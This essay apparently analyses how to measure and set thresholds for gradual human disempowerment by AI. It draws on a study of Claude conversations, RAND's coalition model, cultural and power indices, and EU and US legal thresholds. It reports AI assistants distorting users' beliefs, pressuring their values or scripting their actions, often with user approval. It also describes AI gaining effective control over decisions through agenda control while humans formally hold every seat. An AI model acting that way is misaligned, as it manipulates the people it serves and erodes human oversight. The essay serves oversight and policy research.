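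The researchers most worried about these risks tend to treat measurement as an unsolved problem. Kulveit and colleagues call for metrics of human influence in the economy, culture and politics. Fujimoto and Benz think gradual disempowerment first needs a formal definition, and that studies tracking it over time might then detect it before its worst effects. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that tracking many small disruptions may be impossible, and replies that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. This reply explains why monitoring would be valuable, but doesn't show whether any particular indicator would give enough warning.

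## The case that better measures could give structural risks thresholds

Most tests for biological weapons came after companies had listed the risk, and structural risks may be at a similar stage. If hardly anyone has tried to measure structural risks, the lack of measures today is weak evidence that they can't be measured. Several groups have made serious attempts since the start of 2026, one with an unusually large amount of data.

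### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper.

They needed a definition they could apply to a single conversation. They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. In their example, a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince the resident that the land is only scrub. It might also pressure the resident into ranking economic needs above the forest, or write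 a public comment for them that doesn't reflect what they think.

A transcript rarely shows what someone deeply values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. They used a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, an assistant might fail to correct a wrong statistic in a mild case, and confirm a user's delusion about a government plot in a severe one.

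AI models did the rating, so no researcher had to read users' private conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as requests for help with code, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,000 or so. To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 other conversations on seven scales, three for the types of disempowerment and four for conditions that might make it more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Opus matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. In a separate check, Haiku wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential.

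The table combines rates from the paper with those in Anthropic's summary of it. The last column counts conversations with signs that the harm had happened, such as a user sending a message Claude had written and then telling Claude "it wasn't me". Those signs could appear in moderate cases as well as severe ones.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
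| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

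Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. In this sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about broken code, and personal conversations make up more of the sample.

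Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users had evidently acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still gave above-average ratings. A threshold based on user satisfaction would therefore be misleading, because satisfaction can rise as people's beliefs get less accurate.

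This fits the worry that people can't judge how well something serves them once it has shaped what they think. But the study suggests that this worry applies most to values. An outsider can check whether the land is forest or scrub, however pleased the resident is with the answer, but nobody can check a resident's values in the same way. The researchers found no cases of actual harm involving values, though they warn that such harm may have happened unnoticed.

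A threshold for this kind of harm looks about as feasible as some that companies have already adopted. Suppose Anthropic promised to change its training if more than 1 in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential to distort beliefs. If Opus wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the rate it measured, and a check on 50 conversations couldn't detect an error that rare. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't give precise estimates. But a steady error would matter less if the threshold were based on change, such as a doubling within a year. The researchers have published their prompts, so other developers could run the same test on their own products.

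### Why harm to individuals is not yet a loss of collective influence

The definition deliberately ignores how much power someone has. Sharma and colleagues write that people can be empowered in very different circumstances, and one of their examples is a prisoner. A prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her own values could count as fully empowered in their sense. So could every citizen of a country where AI does most of the work and votes change very little, as long as the citizens saw this clearly. Conversely, a man who sends his former partner a message he regrets has suffered a real harm, but his government is as answerable to him as before.

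Harm to individuals could still add up to collective harm. Suppose 10,000 residents ask the same assistant to help them comment on the plan to clear the forest, and it pushes each of them slightly towards approval. If the residents had made separate mistakes, many would have cancelled out, but the assistant pushes everyone in the same direction, so the council would get a misleading picture of what its residents want.

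Sharma and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen through work. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. Those teams may win even if their work departs from their human members' values, as long as it is cheaper or better, and more of the economy and culture would then come from them. The researchers didn't test this, and they leave structural forms of disempowerment to future research. They also note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much individual disempowerment.

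Their reason for studying individuals is a small example of the measurability explanation. The team included researchers who had helped to describe the structural risk, and they wanted in principle to measure every form of disempowerment. But privacy rules restricted them to single transcripts, and they chose a form that was "tractable to investigate".

### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, start with groups instead. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

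Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and whether those members are humans or AI systems. They also describe three ways for humans to lose influence over decisions. People can drop out of decision-making roles (human disenfranchisement), AI systems can gain decision-making power (AI enfranchisement), or AI systems can control which options reach the people who decide (AI agenda control).

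For example, suppose a company's board has five seats and needs three votes to make a decision. There are ten ways to pick three of the five members, so the board has ten minimal decisive coalitions. The shareholders then replace human directors with AI systems, one at a time.

| AI seats | All-human majorities of three | Mixed majorities of three | All-AI majorities of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
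| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement changes one seat, but some matter more than others. With two AI seats, the three remaining humans can still pass anything they agree on. With three, the AI systems can pass anything they agree on without a human vote, and the humans need at least one AI vote to pass anything. This gives a natural line between two AI seats and three, which answers the objection that a series of small steps never has one, at least for institutions with written voting rules.

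The threshold depends on the voting rule. If the board needs four votes to act, humans lose the power to decide alone as soon as a second AI system joins, but the AI systems don't gain that power until they hold four seats. In between, each side can block the other. Anyone setting a threshold for this board would have to choose whether to protect the humans' power to act or their power to stop the AI systems from acting.

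The size of the minimal coalitions stays at three in every row of the table, so this measure would not show the change. It is more useful for detecting disenfranchisement. If the company cut its board from five people to three and added no AI systems, the minimal coalitions would shrink from three members to two.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The board would reach it if a new rule let one AI system decide everything alone, or if a human founder took complete control. Anyone using the model to track AI therefore has to look at who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are.

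Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. For the five-seat board, the rule might require that at least one all-human majority always be possible, which would allow two AI seats. Such a minimum is a society-level threshold, but they don't propose one number for every area. They think the requirements should depend on what makes decisions in each area legitimate and how easily people could reverse those decisions.

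### When people only appear to decide

Now suppose that all five directors are human, but each of them asks the same AI system how to vote and always follows its advice. By seat count, the board has the maximum of ten all-human majorities, yet the AI system decides every vote. If we measure actual influence instead, this board has already reached the end state.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe this possibility for a whole civilisation, where formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared. Their requirement that the loss be irreversible matters for the board too. The directors could stop following the advice this year, but they might not be able to in 20 years if nobody on the board could read a balance sheet without help by then.

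Agenda control covers part of this problem. If the board must choose a supplier and an AI system cuts 200 bids to three, the directors can debate those three and reject the system's favourite, but they never see the other 197. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options that the AI has excluded. The model therefore allows for humans losing control while they still hold every seat.

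But a director who sees all 200 bids and defers to the AI's recommendation still controls the agenda. That case is closer to AI enfranchisement, which Boudreaux describes as AI systems effectively becoming members of the deciding group. The AI system has no seat, so counting it as a member requires finding out how much the humans depend on it.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions the AI handles. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If officials change 1% of an AI system's recommendations, they may be approving the rest without reading them, or the system may be right 99% of the time.

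An auditor could separate these explanations by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. Catching 90 out of 100 would show that officials were reading the recommendations, but if they caught only five, their approval would mean very little. Agenda control needs a different test, because planted errors can't reveal a missing option. A separate human team could list its own options for a random sample of decisions, and the auditor could check what the AI system had left out. These tests would be slow and expensive, but so are laboratory trials of biological uplift. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

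### Which proposed indicators have data

Most institutions don't decide by vote, and markets and cultures have no voting members. Kulveit and colleagues propose a wider set of indicators. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that humans create and the number and depth of relationships between people and AI. For the state, they suggest the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policy and security forces, and how effectively ordinary democratic methods still influence outcomes.

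Some of the economic data already exist. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) draws on public sources for AI investment, the share of firms using AI, the number of robots, energy use by computing, and shifts in employment. These figures measure how fast AI is spreading, but not whether people are losing influence as a result. The study does not estimate AI's effect on employment or inequality.

For culture, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index. It has four parts: how much popular culture humans make, how much of the choice of what to show people humans control, how much people interact with each other and not with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is compared with human culture. The index is a weighted average,

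C = w₁·P + w₂·S + w₃·R + w₄·D

where P, S, R and D are the scores for production, selection, participation and diversity, and the weights add up to one. Each jurisdiction would set its own weights through a political process, which is a reasonable way to handle disagreement about which kinds of influence matter.

An average can hide the change that a threshold should catch. Suppose all four scores start at 0.8 and have equal weight, so the index is 0.8. Over ten years, humans' control over selection falls to 0.2 while the other three scores rise to 1. The index is still 0.8, although AI systems now choose most of what people see. A separate limit for each score would avoid this problem. The limit for selection would need some care, because recommendation algorithms chose much of what people saw online long before language models became common.

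In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a measure of how much power governments, technology companies, universities and the public have over one another because of AI. For each pair of groups, they would record what resources one side has, how it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can affect and by how much, and what both sides lose in the process. For instance, a company might influence a university by funding its research or hiring its staff.

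The index has no data yet. Kim and colleagues have worked out the concept, which is only the first of ten steps in a standard handbook for building indices. They recommend that experts choose the indicators over several rounds of anonymous surveys, so that people from powerful organisations don't dominate. They also warn against reducing power to a single number, but without one the index is harder to use as a threshold. Because the index measures power among groups of people, it would show a few companies gaining control over everyone else, but could easily miss people in every group losing influence to AI systems.

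*AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding* combines 29 indicators specific to AI with 88 that describe the general health of a democracy. Existing democracy indices mostly record damage that has already happened. The paper argues that this would be too late for AI-related damage, which may be harder to reverse than earlier kinds, so it favours small, early triggers.

| Indicator | Data available now |
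|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Yes, in official statistics |
| AI investment and firms' use of AI | Yes, from public sources |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No standard series |
| Major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make | No |
| Human-made share of popular culture | No regular count |
| Attachment to AI systems | Partly, from companies' own users |
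| Complexity of legislation | The texts are public, but researchers must choose a measure |
| Human majorities in decision-making bodies | Yes where voting rules are public, but not for informal influence |
| Power of companies, governments and others over one another | No |

The indicators with the best data are the least direct measures of human influence, which is what people care about. Labour's share of income can fall because of trade or oil prices, and a firm that uses AI may still leave every important decision to its staff. There is mostly no data on more direct indicators, such as who really makes a company's major decisions. Test scores for the listed risks are similarly indirect measures of expected harm, but companies at least have those scores.

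*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI advice could erode the general knowledge a community shares. In the model, people need both this general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation to make good decisions. When AI agents give accurate personal advice, people have less reason to learn for themselves, and general knowledge depends on their learning. According to the MIT Stone Center, the model suggests that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off but very accurate AI can leave them worse off, with a critical threshold in the stock of general knowledge. That threshold would be a natural place to set a limit, but nobody publishes a figure for how much general knowledge a society has.

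### Two society-level thresholds already in use

Lawmakers have sometimes chosen a quantity with good data and set a threshold where no natural one existed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. Lawmakers wanted to cover services so large that their failures could affect society as a whole, but the potential for harm does not jump at 45 million users.

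Lawmakers also planned for the number to change. The Commission must adjust it if the EU's population grows or shrinks by at least 5% (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Lawmakers also asked for an early review of the threshold, which the European Commission (2025) carried out that November.

Services publish their own user numbers, and the Commission then designates those above the threshold. A designated service has four months to start meeting the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates, including risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights. It must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission supervises compliance and can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

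On 31 August 2026, the European Commission applied this threshold to an AI product. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess risks from ChatGPT, including its effects on elections, because of how many people use it, not because of what the model can do. Some of these risks are structural, so the designation is good evidence that a structural risk can have a legal trigger.

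It also shows how such triggers fall short. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold, and that they had published options for designating ChatGPT three years earlier. Search is only part of what people do with ChatGPT, and it is unclear whether the rules will cover ordinary chats. Sharma and colleagues found the harm they were looking for in chats of this kind with Claude. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a system related to search.

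The duty to provide access to data may prove the most useful. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe how AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is using this access to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites and so reduce the variety of the media. Outsiders could hardly study this structural risk without Google's data. A crude threshold can therefore help researchers develop better measures, which lawmakers could use to set later thresholds.

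To judge a merger, American competition regulators calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of the market. Under the guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023, they presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. If ten firms each have 10% of a market, a merger between two of them raises the index from 1,000 to 1,200, which is too low to meet the test. If five firms each have 20%, a merger between two of them raises it from 2,000 to 2,800, which meets the test.

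The Justice Department adopted the threshold of 1,800 in 1982, when it corresponded roughly to a market where the four largest firms had 70% of sales. In 2010 the agencies raised it to 2,500 to match how they were then judging mergers, and in 2023 they returned to 1,800 because they thought it better reflected the law and the danger. The guidelines also apply the presumption to a merger that gives one firm more than 30% of the market and raises the index by more than 100 points. The 30% figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court case about two Philadelphia banks. The court declined to name the smallest share that would be dangerous and held only that 30% clearly was.

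A merger that crosses these lines can still go ahead, but the burden shifts to the companies to show that competition would survive, for instance because new rivals could easily enter the market. If the agencies aren't persuaded, they can ask a court to block the deal. The guidelines don't bind the court, but judges have often relied on them.

| | Very large platforms in the EU | Mergers in the United States |
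|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Average monthly users in the EU | Concentration of the market after the merger |
| Level | 45 million | Index above 1,800 and a rise of more than 100 |
| Reason for the level | About 10% of the population | Earlier practice and the regulators' judgement |
| What follows | Risk assessments, audits and access to data | A presumption of harm that the companies can rebut |
| Who acts | The European Commission | The two agencies, then a court |

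### What an AI equivalent would need

Neither number would work as a threshold for gradual disempowerment. People could lose influence through thousands of business tools, none of which has 45 million users. Market concentration could even be low when the risk is high. If 20 AI companies of equal size competed fiercely to replace office workers, the index would be a very low 500, and people might lose their jobs faster than they would under a monopoly. Merger rules also don't apply to a company that comes to dominate a market just by growing.

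The form of these laws is more useful than their numbers. Both use a quantity that officials can check, even though it is only a proxy for harm. Both also leave room for mistakes, because crossing the threshold starts an inquiry and doesn't prove wrongdoing. An AI threshold that only required an audit could rest on a fairly rough measure, whereas one that shut down a system would need strong evidence.

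A hypothetical benefits agency decides a million claims a year, and an AI system recommends a decision on each. A rule could require the national audit office to plant 400 wrong recommendations if officials change fewer than 1% of the recommendations in a year, and to count how many the officials catch. If they catch fewer than half, the agency would have to have people decide a random tenth of its claims without seeing the AI system's recommendations. This would maintain the officials' skills and show how often people's independent decisions differ from the AI system's.

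This rule would catch officials who approve everything with one click, which a simple count of human decisions would miss. A good AI system with attentive officials would pass the audit even if its override rate were low. The numbers are arbitrary, and lawmakers could change them after a few years of results, as regulators have done with mergers. The rule would not help much with agenda control, because someone who decides a benefits claim isn't choosing from a list that an AI system has drawn up. A ministry that used AI to draft policy options would need the separate human list described earlier.

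A threshold's effectiveness depends heavily on who has to act on it. In platform and merger law, a public authority imposes duties on companies, but in gradual disempowerment the institution losing human influence may be the government itself. Fiscal rules show how enforcement can fail when governments police themselves. EU countries have often broken the bloc's limit on budget deficits, and in 2016 the EU let Spain and Portugal off without a fine. An audit office or court would be better placed to enforce a threshold if it didn't rely on the same AI system and the government couldn't easily cut its budget. Every year, it could check whether an organisation could still restore human decision-making, a test Moon and Boudreaux recommend.

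Developers would have a smaller role. The EU's code of practice already lets them use criteria other than capability tiers for risks outside its main four, so a company could adopt a limit based on a test like the one Sharma and colleagues ran. The company could also give auditors the usage data they need. But a developer doesn't know how many officials a ministry has replaced or how often the remaining officials overrule the software, and it has no authority to make the ministry hire people back.

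A threshold for a whole economy would be harder to design than one for an agency. Suppose a law required action if labour's share of national income fell by five percentage points in five years. Official statistics would show the fall, but AI might not be the cause, and wages can stay steady for years while people's bargaining position gets worse. Lawmakers could address the first problem by requiring an investigation into the cause, similar to a merger review. The second problem is more serious because the law might trigger action too late. Lawmakers would need to combine the labour share with earlier signs, such as how many major decisions firms leave to AI systems, but nobody collects those figures yet.
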